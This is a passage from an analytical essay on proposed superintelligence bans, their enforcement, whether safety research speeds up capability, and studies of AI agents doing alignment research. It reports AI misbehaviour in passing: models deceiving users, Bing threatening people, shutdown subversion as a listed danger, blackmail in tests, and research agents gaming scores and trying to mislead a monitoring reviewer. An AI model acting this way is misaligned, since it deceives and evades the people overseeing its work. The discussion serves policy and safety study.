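The British draft clearly covers research, since people accused of intentionally developing a superintelligence could not defend themselves by showing that the work was "an adjunct to research for other purposes". No clause mentions publication, but because helping someone else develop a superintelligence would be a crime, a prosecutor could charge a researcher who published a method in order to spread it, or perhaps one who published it without thinking about the risk. Possessing a model would not be a separate offence, but after a conviction the court would have to order the destruction of the weights, code and research records, unless investigators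 needed them. Such an order goes beyond stopping a project, because it is meant to make people lose knowledge they already have.

Paying for research is not an offence in itself, but a court could treat funding decisions as evidence that someone directed the research. The draft applies only to work done at least partly in the United Kingdom, so it would not stop a British investor from funding a laboratory that worked entirely overseas.

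Sanders and Casar's summaries mention developing and deploying superintelligence but not publishing, possessing or funding anything. If a law banned only development, whether it covered a theoretical paper would depend on how courts interpreted the word "develop".

Neither bill is likely to become law soon. The American bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), although several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed it. Alex Sobel introduced the British one as a private member's bill, a kind that Parliament very rarely has time to pass. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported the same day that the government would not support the bill but was exploring narrower measures against national security risks.

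### Bans that catch too much

Both bills are meant to stop development before it reaches superintelligence, so they have to describe the warning signs. Casar has highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call says include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify their own functions, or to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Current models already lie to users at times, so if any capacity for deception counted, the ban would cover products that millions of people use. Casar presumably doesn't intend this, since he says the bill would not pause all AI and he hopes for medical breakthroughs. The ban would need a threshold for deception, but there is no agreed way to measure it.

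The 3 September announcement, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, also listed systems with dangerous abilities "like subverting shutdown commands" among those to be forbidden. Under the later summary, officials would instead supervise the removal of such abilities. This change is sensible because a developer who finds a dangerous ability in a test should have a reason to report and remove it.

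The British draft defines its warning signs more carefully but attaches much heavier penalties to them. Suppose a security firm trains an AI to break into its clients' networks, with their permission, so that the clients can repair the flaws. The AI could break into networks without permission just as easily, so the firm has deliberately improved a precursor skill, and its directors could face life in prison. An AI that earns enough from running an online shop to rent its own servers might have another precursor skill, the ability to acquire financial resources.

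Developers could also break the law without aiming to build superintelligence or improve a precursor skill. Writing software and finding flaws in it require much the same knowledge, so a model that is better at coding will often be better at hacking. Under the draft, a court would presume a substantial risk of superintelligence whenever someone's work had materially improved a precursor skill. The prosecution would still have to show that a reasonable person with the same expertise would not have gone ahead. Careful containment would help the developer little, because the draft gives credit for precautions that prevent a superintelligence, not for those that manage one.

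The draft has some protections against overreach. Ministers would have to explain to Parliament why their rules on precursor skills restricted no more than the danger required, and review that explanation at least every six months. Developers who had taken the prescribed precautions could report accidental results without fear of being charged. Even so, a life sentence is a strange penalty for improving a skill that also protects hospitals and banks from hackers. Requiring a licence for such work would deal with the same danger with fewer drawbacks.

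Doubts about scope have also kept away possible supporters. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that his group wanted "a more measured approach".

### Freedom of speech

A ban on research would go further than a limit on training compute, which restricts only what people do with machines. It would also restrict what they write, teach and discuss, since an improvement to an algorithm can be a page of mathematics. An American appeals court held in 2000 that the constitutional right to free speech protects computer source code, so a ban on publishing training methods would be challenged in court.

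Scher and colleagues point out that the United States already restricts the publication of nuclear research. The law covers information about nuclear weapon design even when a private citizen works it out from public sources, but courts have hardly tested it. In 1979, a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Six months later, a newspaper printed similar information in a reader's letter, and the government dropped the case before a higher court could rule. The precedent is therefore legally weak, and the case shows how hard it is to suppress information that several people can work out for themselves.

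The government would find it harder to justify restricting AI research than bomb design. Very few people have a peaceful use for a hydrogen bomb design, while a faster training method is useful to almost everyone who trains models, including hospitals and universities.

A legislature could avoid most of this conflict by banning experiments but not publication. It would then have to rely on limits on chips and training to stop anyone from using published research, and algorithmic progress makes those limits less effective. The choice is easier if the ban is meant to last only a few years, because open publication could do less damage in that time.

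### Checking what researchers do

Chip controls could not enforce a ban on research, so officials would have to watch the researchers. People can test many ideas on small models, and training a model with a billion weights on 20 billion tokens takes about 10²⁰ FLOP, a hundredth of the amount that would need approval.

Scher and colleagues think a ban on superintelligence research is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. Governments could interview these people, protect whistleblowers and use intelligence services, and each would be free to check the others independently. A government that found a violation could start with diplomacy and sanctions, then escalate to other ways of disrupting the project.

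All these methods depend on people who know about the secret work and might reveal it. If AI systems do most of the work, a secret project might need only five people instead of 100. If each person had a 2% chance of leaking each year, the project's yearly chance of exposure would fall from 87% to about 10%. Inspectors would also learn less from interviews, because someone who supervises AI systems doing research need not be well known in the field and might not be on any list of people to interview.

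The agreement would leave existing models in use, including any that can do the research it forbids. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's AI research. Sixteen H100 chips have enough memory to hold a model with a trillion weights. Kimi K2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone has been able to download since 2025, is about that size. A small group could legally keep such a model on its own hardware and secretly use it to look for better algorithms.

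Scher and colleagues anticipate part of this. They want to stop development before an AI can substantially automate AI research. They say that after that point governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, and they expect such controls to be more invasive. They claimed that the agreement would be technically sufficient for the situation in 2025, but warned that the technical situation could deteriorate.

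Verifying a ban has probably become harder, but it is not hopeless. METR found that Anthropic's AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, so a secret project would still need some skilled people. It would also eventually need to test its ideas on larger models, and inspectors could look for the chips. Verification would be much weaker if an AI could invent a method and predict from small experiments how well it would work at a large scale, because people would then have only one big training run to hide.

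Both bills address automated research. Casar says the American bill would halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". The British draft makes it a crime to pursue AI research in which an AI sets the aims or methods, unless a person has specified or approved them before each important stage. A company could comply by having an employee approve every plan the AI proposed. The draft's rules on precursor skills do not count "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement, but its rules on automated research have no such exclusion. Adding one would close the most obvious gap, although an inspector would still have to determine whether the employee had understood the plan.

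### Surveillance and authoritarian abuse

Governments that track chips, monitor training runs and keep lists of researchers could use the same powers for other purposes. An official who can demand an explanation of a company's research can pass its secrets to a favoured competitor. A government that decides which AI people may build could refuse permission to its critics. The United States and China would be the first members of the agreement's governing council, which would give them great influence over what the rest of the world could develop.

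The British draft would let the Home Secretary authorise inspectors to enter business premises and test a company's systems without a court warrant. The Home Secretary could also order a company that had broken no rule to stop work for up to six months at a time, but would have to give Parliament reasons for renewing an order. Inspectors could not enter private homes under this power.

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement could be misused, but argue that the present course is far more likely to end in authoritarian rule. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys its makers, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They also note that many of the necessary powers already exist, since the United States inspects nuclear facilities, controls exports and carries out extensive surveillance. To limit abuse, they suggest narrow legal authority,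 transparency and control by several countries.

This reply is persuasive to someone who expects developers to control superintelligence. But Scher and colleagues think alignment is unlikely to be solved in time, which makes extinction a likelier result of the present course than a dictatorship by superintelligence's makers. For people who doubt that anyone is close to building a superintelligence, the new powers would certainly do harm and bring little benefit. The proposed safeguards would also work best where courts and journalists are independent, and would do little to restrain a government that is already authoritarian.

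## Whether safety research speeds up capability research

Scher and colleagues want to stop the search for superintelligence while safety research continues. Their plan depends on separating the two, but safety research sometimes helps developers build more capable systems. Researchers call such an unintended gain a capability externality. If these gains are large, funding safety research to avoid a dangerous superintelligence could lead to one sooner.

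### How to classify research

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, argued in 2024 that alignment and capability are properties of AI systems and are poor categories for research. Nobody can reliably predict what a discovery will lead to, as the history of the transformer shows. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, since someone who thinks alignment is extremely hard will regard most existing safety work as useless or harmful. Most machine learning research fits neither category, because it only improves performance on narrow tasks.

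Ngo would instead ask whether a project deals with a model's worst behaviour or its average behaviour, and whether it tries to explain the model's internal reasoning or only its outputs. By these criteria, making models larger is the clearest example of capability research, and theoretical work on how agents reason is among the clearest examples of alignment research. Answering these questions in advance is easier than predicting what a project will lead to. But a good theory of how models reason could also be what a developer needs to build a better model.

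Others would judge a project by whether it advances safety by a larger proportion than capability. The worked example from Bostrom's model shows why the proportion matters. In that example, the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls with safety research at a rate *k* of 0.1. Suppose someone will be able to build a superintelligence in *T* years and will launch it immediately. If a project speeds up safety research by a fraction *a* and capability research by a fraction *b*, the risk at launch is

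*P* = 0.5 × e^(−*kT*(1 + *a*)/(1 + *b*))

so the project lowers the risk only if *a* is greater than *b*. If *T* is ten years, the risk at launch is 18.4% without the project. A project that speeds up safety by 5% and capability by 1% lowers it to 17.7%, and one with those effects reversed raises it to 19.1%. (These figures, and the others below that use the same example, are new calculations.)

The formula assumes that only safety research reduces the risk. If half of the reduction came from new laws and institutions, which the project doesn't speed up, the project would have to advance safety research by more than twice as much as capability research. People who expect governments to make good use of extra time should therefore demand more of a safety project.

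Bostrom's advice to slow dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, known as differential technology development, applies the same idea to technology in general. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) proposes that governments and funders do this by influencing the order in which technologies arrive. It cites clean energy as a precedent, since governments have advanced it ahead of dirtier alternatives. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, 2024), recommends delaying risky technologies and advancing three kinds of protective ones. In AI, these might be alignment methods (safety), software that repairs security flaws (defence) and narrow medical AI (a substitute).

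The approach requires people to foresee what a technology will do and change how soon it arrives, and the paper concludes that they sometimes can. AI is a harder case than energy because an alignment method can make the AI system itself more useful, whereas solar panels don't make coal plants burn better.

### How safety work raises capability

The most direct way safety research can speed up capability research is through sales. A model that does what people ask is easier to sell, and the developer can spend the income on training the next one.

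Safety work can also produce better training data. Scalable oversight is research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily check, for example by having one model criticise another's answers. In 2024, OpenAI reported that its critic models had found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that reviewers had rated flawless. Correcting errors like these makes the next model more capable as well as easier to supervise.

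Methods for finding out what a model has learned have a similar double use. Researchers might use them to discover that a model is hiding something from its users, but also to extract useful knowledge that its ordinary outputs don't express, such as facts about how proteins fold.

Finally, safety work can make people willing to deploy a system sooner. Nobody would buy a household robot that occasionally injured children. If engineers fixed that fault, its maker could sell the robot, even if a rarer and worse fault remained.

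Suppose a developer will launch a superintelligence only if the risk of extinction is below 5%, and safety research cuts that risk from 20% to 4%. Without the research, this developer would not have launched, so the research raises the risk from zero to 4%. But if a less careful rival would have launched at 20% and now uses the safer method, the research cuts the risk by 16 percentage points. So the effect depends on how cautious the least cautious developer is.

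### Training on human feedback

The longest argument about capability externalities concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People choose which of a model's answers they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then train the first to produce answers that the second rates highly. Paul Christiano helped develop the method at OpenAI from 2017, as a first step towards aligning systems whose work people can't easily judge.

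Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made models much more useful. In tests that OpenAI published in 2022, people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained partly by RLHF, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, which OpenAI also trained with human feedback, reached an estimated 100 million monthly users about two months after its release in November 2022.

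In 2023, Christiano defended his work on RLHF, arguing that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until somebody has tried the simple solution and seen where it fails. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also use many of the same components. He thought other developers would have adopted RLHF soon anyway. Avoiding it might also have hidden how capable the models already were, making progress slower at first and more abrupt later. He roughly estimated that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

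Oliver Habryka, one of Christiano's critics, replied that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, and that most of its success was due to RLHF. Christiano gave more credit to ChatGPT's chat format and easy access. He thought OpenAI could have achieved much the same result by training the model on examples of good conversations.

In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot insulted and threatened users. Habryka took this as a sign of what happens without RLHF, but outsiders were only guessing at how Microsoft had trained the chatbot, and Microsoft may simply have trained it badly.

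The two ended up closer than they began. Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka estimated eight to 16. In the example above, launching 16 weeks earlier adds about 0.6 percentage points to the risk of extinction, or almost 50 million expected deaths. Because even a short acceleration can add this much risk, the defence of RLHF has to rest on what the method did for safety, or on the claim that others would have developed it just as soon.

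### Interpretability

Interpretability research tries to explain how a model's weights produce its behaviour. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, once wrote that he could not name any leading model that this research had made more accurate. If the research does not improve models' performance, it would be nearly ideal safety research, because it would help people understand AI systems without making the systems more capable.

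A partial counterexample is H3, which Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues designed in 2022 as an alternative to the transformer. They tested their designs partly on a small copying task that came from interpretability research. Researchers in that field had found components in transformers that locate an earlier occurrence of a word and repeat whatever followed it. H3 did not become the basis of a leading model, but several companies have since released models with related designs. Interpretability contributed a useful test, though engineers might well have thought of a similar one themselves.

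Ngo expects a more direct effect. He thinks switching on patterns inside a running model will draw out more capable behaviour as well as more honest behaviour. Outsiders may not notice if this happens, because the leading companies now keep most of their training methods secret. The lack of a public example is therefore weaker evidence against his view than it would have been a few years ago.

### What safety benchmarks measure

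Developers can also present capability gains as progress on safety, a practice that Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to detect. Most of them, including Hendrycks, worked at the Center for AI Safety. They compared safety benchmarks with general capability as follows:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark so that its scores had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
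2. They calculated the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varied most between models, known as the first principal component. It accounted for about 71% of all the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability score and again by each safety benchmark, with a higher score always meaning safer. They then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 100% if they are identical and −100% if one reverses the other.

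Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues therefore concluded that a safety benchmark that correlates about that strongly with capabilities is largely another capability benchmark. They counted correlations below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in oversight research) | 88.8% |
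| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives helpful answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids American stereotypes | 28.5% |
| GCG | Resists automatically generated attacks on its safeguards | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinions | −66.8% |
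| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. More capable models scored better on ETHICS, which tests knowledge of what is right, but worse on MACHIAVELLI, which tests whether models act on it.

The result could also depend on the choice of measure. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because it rewards accuracy as well as calibration. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1%.

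The study mainly shows that capability gains raise many safety scores, not that safety research raises capability. But the two are connected, because a team trying to improve its TruthfulQA score can succeed just by training a more capable model.

The low correlations are also imprecise. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 30% is compatible with a true correlation between about −10% and 60%. The study left out interpretability, which had no established benchmarks, so it can't settle the dispute over H3.

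All the models in the study are now old, and the correlations can change. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that in its own tests GPT-5 was sycophantic less than half as often as its less capable predecessor, GPT-4o. A developer can evidently reverse such a trend if it tries. Earlier that year, Ren and several of the same colleagues published MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked neutrally. Larger models knew more facts but were no more honest, so developers seem to have to work on honesty separately.

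### When alignment helps the wrong people

Better alignment can also increase the harm people do on purpose. A would-be dictator can't carry out a plan with a system that ignores instructions, and alignment methods make systems follow them. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that alignment can lower the risk of a takeover by an AGI while raising the risk of a takeover by whoever controls one. The paper defines AGI as superior to humans in virtually all cognitive capacities, so much of its argument applies to superintelligence.

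These methods mostly work for any goal. Companies use RLHF to make models refuse dangerous requests, but someone who can retrain a model can use the same method to make it comply. Even a small amount of further training can remove its refusals. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges that its variant of RLHF, in which a model supplies the feedback in place of people, also makes harmful systems easier to train. Corrigibility, or accepting correction from humans, has the same drawback, because someone who stole a corrigible system could correct it too.

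A superintelligence might have the goal of resisting misuse, and would probably be good at it. But customers may not want an assistant that refuses their orders, and a system that nobody can redirect is dangerous if its makers got its goals slightly wrong.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung treat this as a trade-off to investigate method by method, because some safety work may avoid it. Robustness research, for example, is meant to keep a model's behaviour stable when someone feeds it misleading inputs, without giving anyone a new way to choose the model's goals. But this protects the public only if the people who trained the model meant well.

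The argument is a good reason to pair alignment with controls on who can retrain a system, but it does little to justify leaving a superintelligence misaligned. A misaligned superintelligence could be lethal no matter who owned it, whereas laws and security can at least reduce the number of people able to misuse an aligned one.

### Choosing research with few side effects

Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside advised safety researchers in 2022 to choose projects that do little to improve general capability, and to check this by measuring both safety and capability. In image recognition, for instance, more accurate models are usually also better at detecting pictures that belong to none of the categories they were trained on. But if that trend continued, even a perfectly accurate model would rate an unfamiliar picture as more unusual than a familiar one only about 88% of the time. A real safety advance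 would improve detection more than the trend predicts.

They also recommended separating goals that mix safety with capability. Truthfulness, for example, combines accuracy, calibration and honesty. Safety researchers can work on calibration and honesty, and leave accuracy to other researchers.

Critics replied that this defines capability too narrowly. Companies had held back products because their models confidently stated falsehoods, so a more honest or robust model would be worth more even if its test scores stayed the same. Hendrycks answered that this effect is much smaller than that of a direct gain in capability. He added that if any commercial benefit counted against a project, even warning people about AI would be wrong, since warnings attract investors. He is right that such a rule would forbid too much, but his own test relies on measurements made today, which can't detect an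 idea that other people will find a use for in ten years.

### Withholding results

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and his colleagues work, worried about that kind of idea. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, its director, Nate Soares, announced that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them.

Soares thought it very difficult to tell in advance whether a successful theory of alignment would also advance capabilities. It might resemble interval arithmetic, which calculates with an upper and a lower bound for each number and protects against rounding errors, but doesn't make computers any faster. Or it might resemble probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph but was central to the development of software that can. MIRI's researchers had also noticed that they shied away from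 ideas that might be dangerous to publish, and that they thought more freely in closed meetings.

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said MIRI's secrecy policy would at least generate data about its consequences, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), but it has generated very little. In 2020, MIRI said it had lost hope in the main research it had begun in 2017, and in 2024 it made policy and public communication its priority. Because MIRI kept so much of the work private, outsiders can't tell whether secrecy prevented a capability gain, slowed the research by shielding it from criticism, or made no difference.

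Soares noted that secrecy matters less if deep learning is already close to AGI, because a new theory would then have little time to influence capability research. By that reasoning, secrecy about abstract theory is harder to justify now than it was in 2018. The reasoning doesn't apply to a practical training method, which a rival could adopt within months.

### Stopping safety research

A few people in the field would stop most safety research. They argue that today's AI systems fail in obvious and manageable ways, and that fixing those failures leaves only ones too subtle for people to understand. In their view, the research also gives AI companies free help in making their products reliable. If it stopped, the public would see the harm while it was still small, and might demand that the companies slow down.

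The usual reply is that there are too few safety researchers to speed up capability research much. Suppose there are 100 of them and 1,000 capability researchers of equal ability. If all 100 switched to capability research, the field would move at most 10% faster, so the speedup they cause by accident must usually be much smaller. If it were 1%, the risk at launch in the earlier example would be 18.6%, compared with 18.4% if safety research caused no speedup and 50% if there were no safety research.

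The numbers of researchers are rough guesses, and averages can mislead, since RLHF probably advanced capability more than hundreds of ordinary projects did. But even if safety research doubled the speed of capability research, the risk at launch in the example would be 30%, still well below 50%. Stopping safety research makes sense only for someone who thinks that present safety research will do almost nothing to make a superintelligence safe, or that governments would use the extra time much better.

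It would also be hard to stop the safety research most likely to raise capability, because it makes products reliable and companies would keep paying for it. Independent researchers would give up instead, and they do more of the theoretical work that no company has a commercial reason to fund.

A less drastic proposal is for safety researchers to focus on problems that will arise only in much more powerful systems, since solving those does little for today's products. But such problems are hard to identify in advance, and testing a solution may require a system powerful enough to have them.

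## Whether safety research needs more capable systems

Some AI companies warn that superintelligence could be catastrophic but keep building towards it. One reason they give is that safety researchers need the most capable models, because the important problems appear only in those models and the models are also the best tools for solving them. If that is right, a ban on new frontier models would also hold back the research that might make a superintelligence safe.

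### The case for working at the frontier

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that a major reason the company exists is its belief that "it's necessary to do safety research on 'frontier' AI systems". The most serious problems might arise only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. Constitutional AI, for example, needs a model that can criticise answers well enough to improve them. Researchers also need to see how methods and behaviour change as models grow. Anthropic also expected that, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models could produce convincing evidence of the danger.

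Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made a similar claim a few weeks earlier in the company's post *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He called it a "false dichotomy" to discuss safety and capability separately, and wrote that "Our best safety work has come from working with our most capable models." But the same post says that a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe, and that developers may need to slow down together at critical moments.

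Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans have changed more clearly since 2023 than their views of research have. Amodei now wants the industry to slow down, whereas the 2023 document said only that Anthropic might prefer slower progress. But Anthropic's 14-day trial, which gives safety work first use of a new model, suggests the company still thinks safety researchers benefit from the newest models. In 2023, OpenAI planned to build an AI alignment researcher as good as a human one and use it to align more powerful systems. It disbanded the team responsible in 2024, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the plan may be obsolete. OpenAI now aims to build a system that advances AI research in general.

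The opposite view is that theory and older models are enough for most of the important work, and that new capabilities mainly add danger. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that capabilities were running "vastly, vastly ahead" of alignment. If researchers still can't explain how a five-year-old model arrives at its answers, they can do plenty of useful work without a new one. People who hold this view also point out that AI companies profit from the belief that safety requires bigger models, which is a reason to check the belief but doesn't make it false. But theory has a disappointing record, since MIRI lost hope in its main research programme.

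### What 521 pieces of safety research needed

A study from September 2026 compared both views with the published record. It covered 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, taken from three annual reviews of technical AI safety research. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read each one, along with information about the models used in it and the most capable model available at the time. For 477 of them, it scored how far the main result depended on frontier models. It found too little evidence to score the other 44.

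| Score | What the main result needed | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No experiments on AI models | Definitions and proofs about systems that exploit faulty scoring | 12.4% |
| 2 | Older, smaller or specialised models | A training method that helps Llama 2 and other models resist unforeseen attacks | 52.0% |
| 3 | Stronger models helped, but weaker ones also showed the effect | Tests in which models blackmailed people | 32.9% |
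| 4 | A frontier model | Training OpenAI's o1 to reason about safety rules before it answers | 2.7% |

To get a 4, a paper had to contain evidence that weaker models would not have been enough; using a frontier model was not sufficient by itself. Only 13 of the 477 papers met this standard. Another 307 (64.4%) needed no model or only older and weaker ones.

Highly cited papers depended more on model capability. Among the quarter with the most citations per year, 7.3% needed a frontier model and 47.9% benefited from stronger models. Papers with an author at a frontier laboratory were also more likely to need a frontier model than papers from elsewhere (6.1% compared with 1.1%), but these percentages represent only nine and three papers, respectively.

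The differences between subfields were larger. All 43 papers on theory scored 1 or 2, as did 86.5% of the 104 on interpretability. Evaluation, which tests what models can and will do, was the only subfield in which most papers (62.5%) scored 3. Control and monitoring had the highest share of papers that needed a frontier model, at 8.9%. Researchers in that subfield design safeguards that a model may try to get around, and a weak model is a poor test of them.

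The share of papers scoring 1 or 2 fell from 88% in 2019–2022 to about 61% in 2023, after capable chat models had arrived, and has hardly changed since. The share that needed a frontier model fell from 6.5% in 2023 to 1.9% in 2025.

### How far to trust the 2.7%

An AI model scored the papers, and the study's author checked only ten by hand. The two agreed on five. On the other five, they disagreed about whether the paper deserved a 2 or a 3, and the model usually gave the higher score, so the 32.9% may be too high. The finding that few papers needed a frontier model is more reliable, because when the author rewrote the instructions to favour the companies' view, the share scoring 4 in a sample of 100 papers rose from zero to only 5%.

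The choice of papers is a bigger problem. Researchers outside the companies mostly study the models they can get, so their papers show what research is possible with those models, which may not be the research that is most needed. The companies also keep some research private, which would include work on unreleased models. The record also can't contain problems that only future systems will have. If a system starts to hide its goals only when it is smarter than its overseers, no paper from 2025 could have studied a case that arose naturally.

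The study also scores each paper against the frontier models of its own day. A 2025 paper that relied on a year-old model counts as not needing the frontier, even though that model was far more capable than any available in 2020. Nobody could have run the blackmail tests on GPT-2. So the study is good evidence that safety researchers rarely need the latest model. It doesn't show that they would have learned as much if progress had stopped in 2019, and the fall from 88% to 61% suggests they would have learned less.

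### Time at each level

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that even if the companies are right that safety research depends on capable systems, racing would make that research less likely to succeed. If AI develops twice as fast, each generation of models stays at the frontier for half as long, so researchers have half the time to study it or use it as a tool before they face the next.

The example from Bostrom's model, in which the risk of extinction starts at 50% and safety research lowers it at a rate *k*, can illustrate this. Suppose AI passes through five levels of capability before someone launches a superintelligence, and better systems make safety research four times as fast, so that *k* is 0.04 at the first level, then 0.07, 0.10, 0.13 and finally 0.16. If AI spends *t* years at each level, the risk at launch is 0.5 × e^(−*S*), where *S* is the sum of *k* × *t* over all five levels.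 (These figures, like the others worked out below, are new calculations.)

| Plan | Years until launch | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Two years at each level | 10 | 18.4% |
| One year at each level | 5 | 30.3% |
| Ten years at the first level, then an immediate launch | 10 | 33.5% |
| One year at each of the first four levels, then 4.1 years at the fifth | 8.1 | 18.4% |

Doubling the speed raises the risk from 18.4% to 30.3%, even though the research benefits greatly from better systems. Spending all ten years at the lowest level is even worse, because researchers never get those systems. The last plan reaches the same safety as the first nearly two years sooner by moving quickly to the fifth level and waiting there. This resembles Bostrom's advice to reach the capability quickly and then pause.

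If safety research does depend on capability, the best plan may be to advance and then stop, which requires that developers can stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a race removes this ability and, as a result, much of the research's value. A test showing that a model is dangerous is of little use to a developer who will release it anyway. The last plan also assumes that a system at the fifth level is safe to keep for four years and that nobody steals it.

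Their argument is weaker if the extra speed comes from extra computing power. A company with twice as many chips could run twice as many AI systems on safety research, and perhaps do the same work in half the time. But they expect competition to push companies to use most of those systems for capability research. Some things, such as passing a law or watching how a model behaves over months of use, also take time however many chips a company has.

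### AI systems as safety researchers

The companies' other reason for wanting capable models is that the models could do the safety research themselves. Two studies from Anthropic's fellowship programme have tested whether models can do this.

The earlier one, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), was about a weak model teaching a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence. A score of 0 meant the strong model ended up no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in another five days, for about $18,000.

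The agents' best method also worked on mathematics (0.94) and, less well, on programming (0.47). But it brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model. Some of the agents also tried to cheat. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries.

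The second study was broader. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten faults that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy and helping with harmful requests. For each fault, the experiment went as follows:

1. Four agents surveyed the published research and wrote a summary.
2. Five more agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, each proposed a way to retrain a small open model (2 to 7 billion weights) and described it in a short paper.
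3. A separate copy of Claude checked the code. It rejected any method that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks.
5. The agents shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed, so raising a model from 60% to 90% would score 0.75. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any one score is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving the model on only the easiest benchmark. They also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

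Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults, giving them up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because they could learn from their failures while the humans never saw their ideas tested. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which probably did well by luck. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human $150, so a laboratory can afford many more attempts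 by agents.

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align a version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. After 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, and Anthropic's own training has to address many more problems than these ten.

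A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. Mostly, agents resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance, but in eight cases they tried to mislead the reviewer. The agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and one that tried harder might have avoided it.

These studies are good evidence that AI can speed up work on known, measurable faults. The title of the second study's blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits the limit to "well-characterized" failures. That limit matters because an agent can't improve a score that nobody knows how to calculate. Chen and colleagues also expect some faults to appear only when a model works on its own for days, which would make each experiment slow and expensive. Capability research gets results faster, so automation could speed up both kinds of research and still leave safety further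 behind.

### Whether anyone could trust the results

The harder parts of alignment have no benchmark. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the British government's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps show that the next one is safe. They argue that the plan could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments even if no AI deliberately sabotages the research.

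Their reason is that somebody has to judge what the experiments imply about a system that nobody can safely test under real conditions, and human judgement on such questions is unreliable. Training makes this worse, because if developers reward AI for research that people approve of, the remaining errors will be the ones people are least likely to notice. The errors may also be unlike human ones, and an AI may eventually offer arguments that no human can follow. Scientists usually find their mistakes in later experiments, but here a mistake might not be found until a misaligned system has been launched.

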